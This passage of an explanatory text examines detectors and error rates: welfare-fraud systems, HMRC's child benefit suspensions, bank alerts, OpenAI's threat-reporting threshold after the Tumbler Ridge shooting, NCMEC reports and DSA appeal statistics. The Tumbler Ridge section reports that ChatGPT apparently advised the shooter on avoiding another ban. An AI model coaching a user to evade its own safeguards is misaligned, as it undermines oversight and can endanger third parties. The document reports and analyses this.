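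These reviewers knew that the model had flagged the family as risky but not why, so they could not check whether the reason was sound. They could do little but search the whole file for faults, and they were likely to find some because the benefit was complicated.

The tax office then reclaimed parents' entire childcare benefit over small faults. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the state pays €10,000 of it. If the parent can prove paying only €1,900 of the remaining €2,000, a proportionate correction would be about €83. The tax office could instead demand the full €10,000, and the highest administrative court accepted that the law allowed this until October 2019. The office also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

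Some of this harm came from officials' decisions and the repayment rule rather than the model. In 2014 officials stopped payments to more than 200 families because they used a childminding agency under suspicion, before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. The repayment rule would have ruined parents no matter how the tax office had selected them. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

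Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer detector. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications and selected some for investigation. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier applications, and left out nationality, gender and age. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, so the developers adjusted the training data. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often instead. It also selected more applicants than caseworkers did without being better at identifying those who should be investigated, and the city abandoned it.

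Amsterdam's trial did far less damage than the childcare system. The city tested the model on a limited number of cases, measured its errors and ended the trial. An alert led to an investigation rather than a bill for thousands of euros. The city then went back to caseworkers, who may have their own biases.

### When the accused has to do the reviewer's work

MiDAS, Robodebt and the Dutch tax office all required people to disprove a suspicion that the government had not proved. The share of false alerts that get confirmed normally depends on how well reviewers recognise mistakes, but if silence counts as guilt, it depends on how many innocent people miss the letter, are too ill to answer or no longer have their payslips.

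Suppose an agency wrongly flags 10,000 people and 30% of them do not reply in time. It will wrongly penalise those 3,000 people even if its staff judge every reply correctly. People who do not reply, such as those who have just moved or who struggle to read official letters, are also likely to be the least able to afford the loss.

The agency may not notice the problem, because it counts the 3,000 as confirmed fraud in its statistics. A poor detector can then look successful. When Michigan's fraud cases rose fivefold, managers could have taken the increase as proof that MiDAS was finding criminals the old system had missed.

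Collecting a debt before settling whether it is owed makes the harm worse. Someone who has lost a tax refund may miss the rent while looking for old bank statements to challenge the debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia's welfare agency generally stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it. That would protect people who object, but not people like Amato, who learn of the debt only after the money has been taken.

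### British families who seemed never to have flown home

Britain repeated part of this pattern in 2025, although officials say that no computer made the decisions. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Recipients must normally live in the UK. Some move abroad without telling HMRC, and payments can continue wrongly for years because HMRC may have no more contact with a family until the child turns 16.

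HMRC decided to use flight data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to look for these families. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which the Home Office searched for parents who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that the data were unreliable, because they included bookings as well as journeys taken. Experienced staff therefore first checked whether each parent was still working for a British employer, which cleared 527 of 4,183 cases before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC then stopped payments to the other 3,656 families and found 61% of them ineligible.

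For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use, so it hired temporary workers. It decided that the employment check was too difficult for them and moved the check to the end of the process. The data also covered five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC did not notice until later. By October, HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 families.

Some parents had flown out and come home by ferry. Others had flown from Northern Ireland and returned through Dublin and across the land border. Sharna Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but cancelled it because of a serious illness. Two years later she received a letter about it, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry*. A search of the previous 12 months would not have picked up that booking.

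To get their child benefit back, parents who had apparently travelled to most European countries had to complete a form with 73 questions, some about their partner. HMRC, which had not tested the form, also wanted documents such as three months of bank statements and a medical record. An internal report defended stopping payments first, partly because it would prompt people to get in touch, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

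HMRC told auditors that its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. Having staff decide did not help the families, because the staff had no evidence besides the travel data when they acted. In the autumn, HMRC restored a simpler employment check and cleared 5,327 families, using evidence that was already in its own payroll records when it stopped their money.

By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed that about 14,400 families were eligible and about 9,300 were not, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). About 61% of the suspensions had therefore affected families who were entitled to the money. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 suspensions (90%) had affected entitled families.

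In figures published during the exercise, the share of completed cases that ended in a finding of ineligibility rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% two months later. Eligible parents had a strong reason to answer quickly, while HMRC closed most of the other cases later. The final figures are uncertain in both directions. HMRC ends payments to people who do not reply, so the 9,300 may include eligible families who never answered. It also began to accept confirmation by telephone without documents, so some of the 14,400 may not have been eligible.

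A family with two children would have lost about £360 during an eight-week suspension, at 2026–27 rates. HMRC paid the arrears to families it found eligible, but by April 2026 only 51 people had received compensation, an average of about £63. The National Audit Office could not find out how long families had typically waited, because HMRC had not collected the figures.

HMRC started again in March 2026 with a different procedure.

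| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment check | Before contact | Moved to the end, then restored in a simpler form | Before contact |
| Child benefit | Stopped at once | Stopped at once | Continues for at least a month while the parent replies |
| Questions on the first form | 14 | Up to 73 | Up to 15 |
| Share of completed enquiries that found the family ineligible | 61% | 39% | Almost half so far |

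The travel data may not have become much more accurate. If HMRC had removed the 5,327 employed parents in 2025 before stopping any payments, about 51% of the remaining enquiries would have found the family ineligible, close to the early result for 2026. But an innocent parent who answers the first letter in time now keeps the money throughout, so a false alert means a form and some worry rather than the loss of two months of income.

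Waiting to stop payments costs the government little. If all 9,300 ineligible families had two children, paying them for another month would have cost about £1.8 million, some of which HMRC could have recovered. By comparison, HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million.

### From a bank alert to a frozen account

Banks check customers' payments for fraud, which takes money from a customer or the bank, and for money laundering, which hides where criminal money came from. To detect fraud, software scores a card payment within moments and may block it. The customer can often confirm by text message that the payment is genuine, so a false alert may take only a minute to resolve.

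Such false alerts are common. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge and colleagues, 2018), a peer-reviewed paper, cites an estimate that only one in five payments that banks treat as fraud is fraudulent. The researchers trained a model on customers' past habits and tested it on about 1.85 million card transactions from a large bank. The model produced 54% fewer false alerts than the bank's existing system.

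A money-laundering alert takes longer to settle. Suppose a café owner deposits £9,000 in cash after a local festival, three times her usual amount. Monitoring software flags the deposit, and an analyst who doesn't know about the festival reviews her account. If the deposit still seems odd, the analyst passes the case to the bank's reporting officer, who decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency. English courts have defined suspicion as a possibility that is more than fanciful, so the bank must report many people who are probably innocent.

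The report alone may not harm the café owner. But a bank that pays out money it suspects is criminal could be committing an offence, so it may block the payment and ask the agency for consent. The agency has seven working days to reply. If it refuses, the bank must usually wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that by about six months. Meanwhile, the café owner cannot use the money to pay her staff.

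Few alerts lead to a report. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the typical bank, about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter rules, so it has reason to emphasise wasted work, but public bodies have published similar findings. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that authorities investigated only about a tenth of the reports they received.

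None of these figures gives the precision of the alerts. Several alerts can lead to one report, and a customer isn't cleared just because police had no time to follow up a report. Banks seldom learn which of their suspicions were right, so they have little basis for correcting the software or the analysts.

### Why banks close accounts without giving reasons

After an alert, the bank may decide to close the account even if nobody has proved any wrongdoing. In 2018 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported that firms had turned away about 1.15 million prospective customers in a year and dropped about 375,000 existing ones because of concerns about financial crime. Nobody knows how many of them were innocent.

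Closing an innocent customer's account usually costs a bank less than keeping a money launderer's account open. Suppose an innocent customer is worth £200 to the bank, and keeping a launderer would cost it an average of £20,000 in fines and investigations. By the threshold formula, the bank does best to close any account with more than about a 1% chance of belonging to a launderer. Most of the customers it lost would then be honest. As in the earlier example of the blocked rent payment, the bank's calculation leaves out the harm to the customer.

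The penalties for missing a crime can be far larger than in this example. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay US authorities about $3 billion after failing to monitor its customers' transactions properly. In Britain, bank employees who fail to report a suspicion can go to prison for up to five years. Banks face no comparable penalty for closing an honest person's account.

Secrecy rules make these mistakes harder to correct. British bank staff can go to prison for up to two years for "tipping off", which means revealing a report in a way that could harm an investigation. If a bank explained only its harmless decisions, customers who received no explanation could guess that it had reported them, so it is safer for the bank to tell everyone as little as possible. For contracts made since April 2026, British banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a reason when they close an account, but there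 are exceptions for suspected crime.

The café owner could clear up the suspicion with a festival permit and her till receipts, but she does not know anyone wants them. Even MiDAS sent its targets a questionnaire, but a customer whose bank says nothing cannot tell which transaction caused the problem and may run into it again at the next bank.

When a bank doesn't explain why it delayed a payment, the customer can also lose money elsewhere. In 2006 and 2007, HSBC delayed several payments for a customer, Jayesh Shah, because it suspected money laundering, and did not tell him why. Shah said that one of the people waiting for money went to the police in Zimbabwe, who froze his investments there. He claimed losses of more than $300 million. In 2012 an English court dismissed his claim because the bank's suspicion had been genuine, and the bank did not have to show that Shah had done anything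 wrong.

### What the controls save

Criminals and mistaken payments also cost other people money. Britain's main benefits department overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of its spending on benefits, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2026). That total includes honest mistakes and the department's own errors, so better fraud detection could recover only part of it.

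UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says criminals stole about £1.17 billion from British customers in 2024 and banks stopped another £1.45 billion in unauthorised payments. The second figure depends on how banks classify the payments they block, but even half would be a large saving. A person whose bank stops a thief from emptying a savings account gains far more than most people lose by having to confirm a genuine purchase.

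Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have good reason to suspect that a fraudster is behind it. They can use that time to call the customer, who may know at once whether the payment is genuine. When a bank suspects money laundering, calling the customer could warn a criminal, so the bank often has to decide without asking them.

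## What goes wrong when a correct alert is not acted on?

A bank that holds a suspicious payment is at least acting on its alert. An alert can also be correct and protect nobody, because the organisation does nothing or chooses a response that doesn't stop the danger. How many attacks a detector helps to prevent depends on every stage after it:

> attacks prevented = planned attacks × share detected × confirmation rate for true alerts × chance of a report to police × chance that police succeed

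Suppose 100 users of a chatbot are each planning an attack. The detector flags 95 of them, reviewers uphold 90% of those alerts, the company reports one in ten of the upheld cases to the police, and the police prevent half of the attacks they hear about. On average, this prevents about 4.3 attacks. A detector that flagged all 100 users would raise the average only to 4.5, while reporting twice as many of the upheld cases would raise it to about 8.6.

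### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

She had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

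Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Some thought the shooter's messages might point to real violence and urged managers to warn the Canadian authorities, but the managers decided against it, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026).

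So the detector worked, and at least some of the people who saw the alert took it seriously. The case went no further because OpenAI's rule for reporting users required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI defended a high threshold by saying that unannounced police visits to someone's home can be distressing and that reports raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

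A threat can be credible without being imminent. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the danger may not have been imminent in June 2025, and the managers may have applied the rule correctly. The threshold formula from the fraud example doesn't include timing, and under it even a small chance of a mass killing could justify a visit. A rule that also requires imminence excludes people who have serious intentions but whose plans are still vague, even though police and doctors would have more time to deal with them.

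OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account but told nobody outside the company about her. She had a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, although it had a system for spotting banned users who return. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a report by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid another ban.

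### Would a report have made a difference?

Nobody has established whether a report to the police would have prevented the attack. Officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily taken guns away. A report might have given them a reason to go back and check whether the attacker could still get a gun. But the attack happened even though they already knew her, so one more warning might not have changed what they did.

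British Columbia's chief coroner has announced an inquest that will consider firearms oversight, mental health care and how technology companies share information with police. He cannot force OpenAI to take part, Medicine Hat News (2026) reports. The inquest's timing depends on when the police and the coroners finish their investigations, according to CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*.

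Some evidence may come out sooner through the courts. The provincial government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence, and on 3 December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of the attacker's conversations with only narrow redactions (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The lawsuits concern both ChatGPT's replies to her and OpenAI's decision not to call the police. OpenAI is asking the judge to dismiss them, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

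OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. The company has also relaxed its reporting criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time before OpenAI makes a report. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

She said this revision began several months before her letter, so OpenAI was already rethinking its criteria before the attack. But new criteria help only with new alerts unless someone also applies them to the old ones. In March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review again every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

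### How reports of child abuse reach the police

OpenAI chose its own threshold for reporting threats, but federal law requires US companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it. They report to NCMEC, the clearing house that received Google's reports about Mark and Cassio, the two fathers who had photographed their sons for a doctor.

NCMEC's staff and software label the files, look for signs that a child is in immediate danger and try to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC then passes the report to the police force best placed to deal with it. In the United States, this is often a regional task force on internet crimes against children. Most reports go to police abroad, because 77% concern users in other countries.

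NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. It marked more than 53,000 of the reports as urgent, or about 1 in 400. Someone has to find those cases among the rest, and a mistake can leave a child with an abuser.

Many reports are correct but of little use to the police. More than 10% of company reports lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened, so NCMEC could not send them to a local force. Amazon's AI division submitted more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in AI training data, and none of the reports included usable information about an offender or a victim. Many reported files are also copies. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique, and pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. NCMEC uses hash matching to recognise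 files it has already labelled, so its staff can concentrate on new ones.

Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed police officers and staff at NCMEC and technology companies for a 2024 study. They found that police received more reports than they could investigate and often could not tell which to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a man who had uploaded a single image, and only an investigation would reveal that one of the men was also abusing a child.

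Better detectors can relieve some of this pressure. In November 2026, OpenAI released software that looks for abuse images nobody has catalogued. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in the company's early tests, the software cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as the existing system. Reviewers could therefore spend about twice as long on each image.

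### Files that no employee has opened

What police may do with a reported file can depend on whether the company's staff looked at it before reporting it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private files, but it does not restrict private companies. Police may repeat a company's search without a warrant, but they need one to go further than the company did.

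In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this rule to hash matching. Google's software had found that four email attachments matched images that its employees had classified as child abuse. Nobody at Google opened the attachments. Google reported them to NCMEC, which forwarded the report to investigators in San Diego, and an agent there opened the files without a warrant. He described them in his applications for warrants to search Wilson's email account and home.

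The court ruled that the agent had gone further than Google by seeing what the pictures showed. Google knew only that the files matched its list and which category the matching images belonged to. The judges ruled the evidence inadmissible and overturned Wilson's conviction.

Other courts disagree. The Fifth Circuit in 2018 and the Sixth Circuit in 2020 let police open such files without a warrant because a hash match had already made the contents almost certain. In 2024, the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that police need a warrant, but still allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. Police in one state may therefore need a warrant for a file that police elsewhere can open immediately.

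A company can largely avoid this problem by having an employee view the file before reporting it. Suppose the review takes one minute and a warrant application takes an officer two hours. Skipping review of 300 reports would save the company five hours, but police would spend 600 hours on applications if they needed a warrant each time. Review also protects innocent users, because file matches can be wrong, as some were in LinkedIn's reports to European authorities.

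Companies still have good reasons to leave some files unopened. Looking at abuse images can traumatise reviewers, and a match to a well-checked list is usually right. NCMEC's analysts check a file at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list they share with companies. With millions of files, reviewing every match would also delay reports about children in immediate danger.

### When more reports reach fewer dangerous people

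Companies could respond to an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge by reporting more people, but whether this helps depends on what the police can do with the extra reports.

In an invented example, an AI company's reviewers uphold 10,000 alerts about violent conversations in a year, and 20 of the users will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company reports 200 users to the police, including eight of the attackers. Under a looser rule, it reports 2,000 users, including 16 of the attackers. The police have enough staff to investigate 500 reports properly.

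| | Strict rule | Looser rule, police choose at random | Looser rule, police sort well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users reported | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Attackers reported | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Users investigated | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Attackers investigated | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Innocent users investigated | 192 | 496 | 488 |

With the looser rule, the company reports twice as many attackers. But if the police investigate a random quarter of the reports, they reach four attackers instead of eight and question more than twice as many innocent people. They reach more attackers under the looser rule only if they can pick out more than half of those reported. In the last column they find three-quarters, perhaps because they can compare the reports with their own records of earlier visits or registered guns.

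The company can also use the threshold formula to check whether the extra reports are worth making. The 1,800 additional users include eight attackers, or about 0.4%. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, and a visit always prevents the attack, a report is worth making when the probability that the user is an attacker is above about 0.1%, so the extra reports would be justified. If a visit prevented only one attack in ten, the threshold would rise to about 1%, which is too high to justify them.

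A police visit can also do more harm than the example assumes. Officers who expect a gunman may draw their weapons, as they did with Taki Allen at his school in Maryland. People who fear a visit may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, even when the chatbot would have encouraged them to seek help.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic contact the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the company's current procedure. When software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. A small number of serious cases get a longer investigation using set criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The 2025 rule was worded similarly, so the main change is how much evidence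 of a plan reviewers need before they consider a risk imminent and credible.

OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company did not break the figure down by outcome or give an earlier figure for comparison, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people referred were dangerous, or whether OpenAI now reports more people than it did before Tumbler Ridge.

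OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to a news report about a farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and then had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but if the lawyer is right about the records, investigators judged the man's intentions without seeing ChatGPT's side of the conversation.

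Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes more about its bans. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so the totals are a poor guide to violence. The page gives no number for referrals to police over threats. *Law Enforcement Requests* explains how police can ask for a user's records, which is separate from when the company would contact police first.

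The table combines these figures with those in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and its October announcement.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to NCMEC, January to June 2026 | 126,597 | 15,079 |
| Accounts banned, January to June 2026 | None given | 11.4 million |
| Appeals against bans | None given | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | None given | 42,000 |
| Referrals to police over violence | More than 200, July to September 2026 | None given |

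The number of reports to NCMEC doesn't show how many offenders there are, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or file. The gap between the companies' report counts also doesn't show that one is more vigilant, since they have different numbers of users and offer different tools for making and uploading images.

OpenAI has also added responses milder than calling the police. In October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause the account if this happened repeatedly, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. OpenAI can justify these steps with weaker evidence than a police visit would need. But ending a chat, like the ban in June 2025, doesn't alert anyone who could check on the user. Since July 2026, however,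 OpenAI has notified parents if it closes their teenager's account over violence, but only if the family has linked its accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

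## What do appeals put right, and what do they reveal about the error rate?

Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has given people two ways to challenge a platform's decisions about their posts or accounts. They can complain to the platform, which must review the decision, or take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts. Both routes are also open to people who reported a harmful post that the platform left up.

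According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed to platforms against 165 million decisions in the first two years of the Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

The share of decisions reversed on appeal varies widely between services. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. The share was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but did not publish the outcomes.

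Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate". It covers only decisions that somebody contested, so although YouTube's rate is about a fifth of TikTok's, YouTube doesn't necessarily make a fifth as many mistakes per decision. Figures from independent bodies also cover only contested decisions.

### Winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of these independent bodies. Users can submit a dispute for free. The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. The Centre's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026, when it made more than 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average. The Centre saw the content in fewer than 3,000 of these cases, and it overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those.

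| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A reported post left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre can make a default decision, which is a procedural ruling in the user's favour. It made 7,378 of these, or 72% of all its decisions.

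Suspended users fared worst. They sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests, and it could review fewer than 150. Some platforms said they could not find the content, and others sent only the short description from the user's profile. A default decision is formally in the user's favour, but nobody has examined whether the suspension was justified.

Default decisions also make users seem more successful than they are. Maynard reports that independent bodies across the EU decided against platforms in 85.5% of cases in the second half of 2025. The Centre's figure rises from 59% to 88% if its default decisions count as wins for users. The 85.5% therefore probably includes many cases in which nobody saw the content.

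Platforms can ignore even a decision based on a full review, because the DSA requires them to deal with the dispute body in good faith but not to follow its rulings. Hughes (2026), the Centre's chief executive, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the rulings still push platforms to reconsider. Meta did restore a Czech photographer's picture to Facebook about three months after the complaint, and TikTok carried out a ruling in favour of a suspended user in Romania. But of the more than 1,000 decisions the Centre made on disputes from three groups that campaign against hate speech, it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

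Platforms have since become a little more cooperative. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* reports that in September 2026 the Centre saw the content before deciding nearly 100 suspension cases, up from around 10 in May. Google, however, supplied only two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested in a year.

Some users can't go to the Centre because it does not take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. It could not help someone accused over photographs of their own child, as Mark was, or someone whose account hackers had used to post illegal pictures.

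### What a reversal cannot give back

Restoring an account ends the suspension but does not make up for the time it lasted. Suppose a shop sells €200 of goods a day through Instagram and gets its account back after 65 days. It regains its followers, but it has lost €13,000 in sales, and some customers will have gone elsewhere. Similarly, restoring a post that announced a demonstration is no use once the demonstration is over.

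When a platform wrongly leaves a post up, removing it later protects only people who have not yet seen it. In March 2026, a non-profit sent the Centre hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a Champions League football match. The Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the comments were still online, and the players could already have read them.

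The losses are worse when police or welfare agencies make the mistake. Dropping a charge can't give Angela Lipps back the months she spent in jail. Refunding Robodebt's unlawful debts could not undo the suicides linked to the Australian scheme. Clearing an innocent person does not restore their privacy once detectives have read their messages. Compensation can cover some of these losses, but an appeal usually decides only whether the original decision stands.

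### One reversal rate, two error rates

People are more likely to appeal if they know they can, care about the post and expect to win. Hughes recalls that most people in the EU didn't know dispute bodies existed when the Centre opened in November 2024. A spammer who loses an account may open another one, while a photographer may appeal over a single picture. This would push the reversal rate above the error rate. Innocent users who don't understand the notice may give up, which would lower the reversal rate.

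In an invented example, two platforms each remove 100,000 posts, and their appeals staff always decide correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of wronged users who appeal | 60% | 3% |
| Successful appeals | 600 | 600 |
| Unsuccessful appeals | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 1% | 20% |
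| Wrongful removals that nobody corrects | 400 | 19,400 |

Both platforms would publish 100,000 removals, 2,000 appeals and 600 reversals, yet platform B makes 20 times as many mistakes. Its users may appeal less often because its notices give no reason or the appeal form is hard to find.

The general relationship is:

> reversal rate = (e × w) ÷ (e × w + (1 − e) × g)

Here e is the share of removals that are wrong, w is the share of wrongly penalised users who appeal, and g is the share of rightly penalised users who appeal. The reversal rate equals the error rate only if w and g are equal, meaning that both groups are equally likely to appeal. To check this, a platform would have to know which users it had wrongly penalised, including those who never appealed.

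A higher reversal rate can be a good sign. If platform B made its appeal form easier to find and twice as many wronged users appealed, it would reverse 1,200 of 2,600 decisions, or 46%. That rate would look worse, but 600 more people would get their posts back.

Successful appeals show that the error rate is at least 0.6% on both platforms, and the 1,400 unsuccessful appeals show that it is at most 98.6%. The rate could be anywhere in between, because there is no information about the people who did not appeal.

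For a real platform, even the minimum error rate is uncertain. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, list the numbers that platforms reported under the DSA for the second half of 2025. TikTok reported taking about 259 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its rules. By Maynard's figures, it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, or 2.8% of that total. But TikTok also reported 97.6% precision for its automated moderation, which would mean only 2.4% of those actions were wrong. If all these figures covered the same decisions, TikTok would have reversed more decisions than it got wrong.

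The figures probably cover different decisions. Some complaints may be about posts that TikTok left up, and both people and software take the actions. TikTok's precision figure could also be too high. The number of actions is uncertain too, because TikTok entered only about 169 million of them in the EU's public database.

A decision can also be reversed even though it was right when it was made. A shop may remove a product because the seller has not supplied a safety certificate, then restore it when the certificate arrives, and this counts as a reversal. Such cases may be one reason for SHEIN's 93.5% reversal rate. Unfounded complaints lower the rate. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months, so its 9.6% may reflect a large number of bad complaints more than unusually careful moderation.

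A decision can be wrong even if nobody appeals it. When Michigan reviewed its unappealed fraud findings, it reversed about 70% of them.

The platforms filed these reports in a common format for the first time in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The format makes it easier to compare the number of decisions across platforms, but it can't remove the bias in who appeals.

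### Why 59% became 74%

The Centre's overturn rate also depends on who sends it cases. The three groups that campaign against hate speech supplied almost half of the cases in which a platform had left a post up and the Centre saw the content. They presumably chose posts they thought clearly broke the rules, and the Centre agreed with them 68% of the time. In the rest of these cases, it overturned the platform's decision a little under 60% of the time. Neither figure measures the share of hate speech that platforms leave up or the share of all reports they wrongly reject.

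The 35% rate for suspensions has a different weakness, because it depends on which content the platforms chose to send. A platform could lower the rate by cooperating mainly in cases it expected to win. There is no evidence that any platform does this, but the missing cases greatly outnumber the reviewed ones.

Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and overturned platforms' decisions in 74% of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). That rate had risen from 59%, but people had also begun to send different cases, so the rise may not mean that platforms had become less accurate. Fraud and scams became the largest category between April and September. The Journal reports that platforms had wrongly left the content up in 86% of about 1,000 such cases.

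The fraud cases explain only a small part of the increase. Without them, the overturn rate would still have been about 71%. The rest could be due to worse decisions by platforms, to users choosing stronger cases or to a change in which content the platforms supplied. The overturn rate doesn't show which of these explanations are correct.

### Checking decisions nobody complained about

A random sample avoids this problem because each decision has a known chance of being selected, whether or not anyone appealed. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 removals at random and finds that 100 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, and the true rate probably lies between about 8% and 12%. Meta uses this method to estimate its own precision, but an independent auditor could choose the sample.

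The auditor also needs a sample of posts that the platform left alone, since a sample of removals can't contain a missed threat. Such violations are rare, so a simple random sample would be mostly harmless posts. The auditor can sample suspicious posts at a higher rate and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

Suppose a platform left a million posts alone, and 10,000 of them had scores just below the threshold. An auditor checks 1,000 of those 10,000 posts and 1,000 of the other 990,000. If the auditor finds 50 violations in the first sample, each represents ten, for a total of 500. If the second sample contains one violation, it represents 990, which brings the estimate to about 1,500 missed violations. This estimate is rough, because it would be 500 if the second sample contained no violations and about 2,500 if it contained two.

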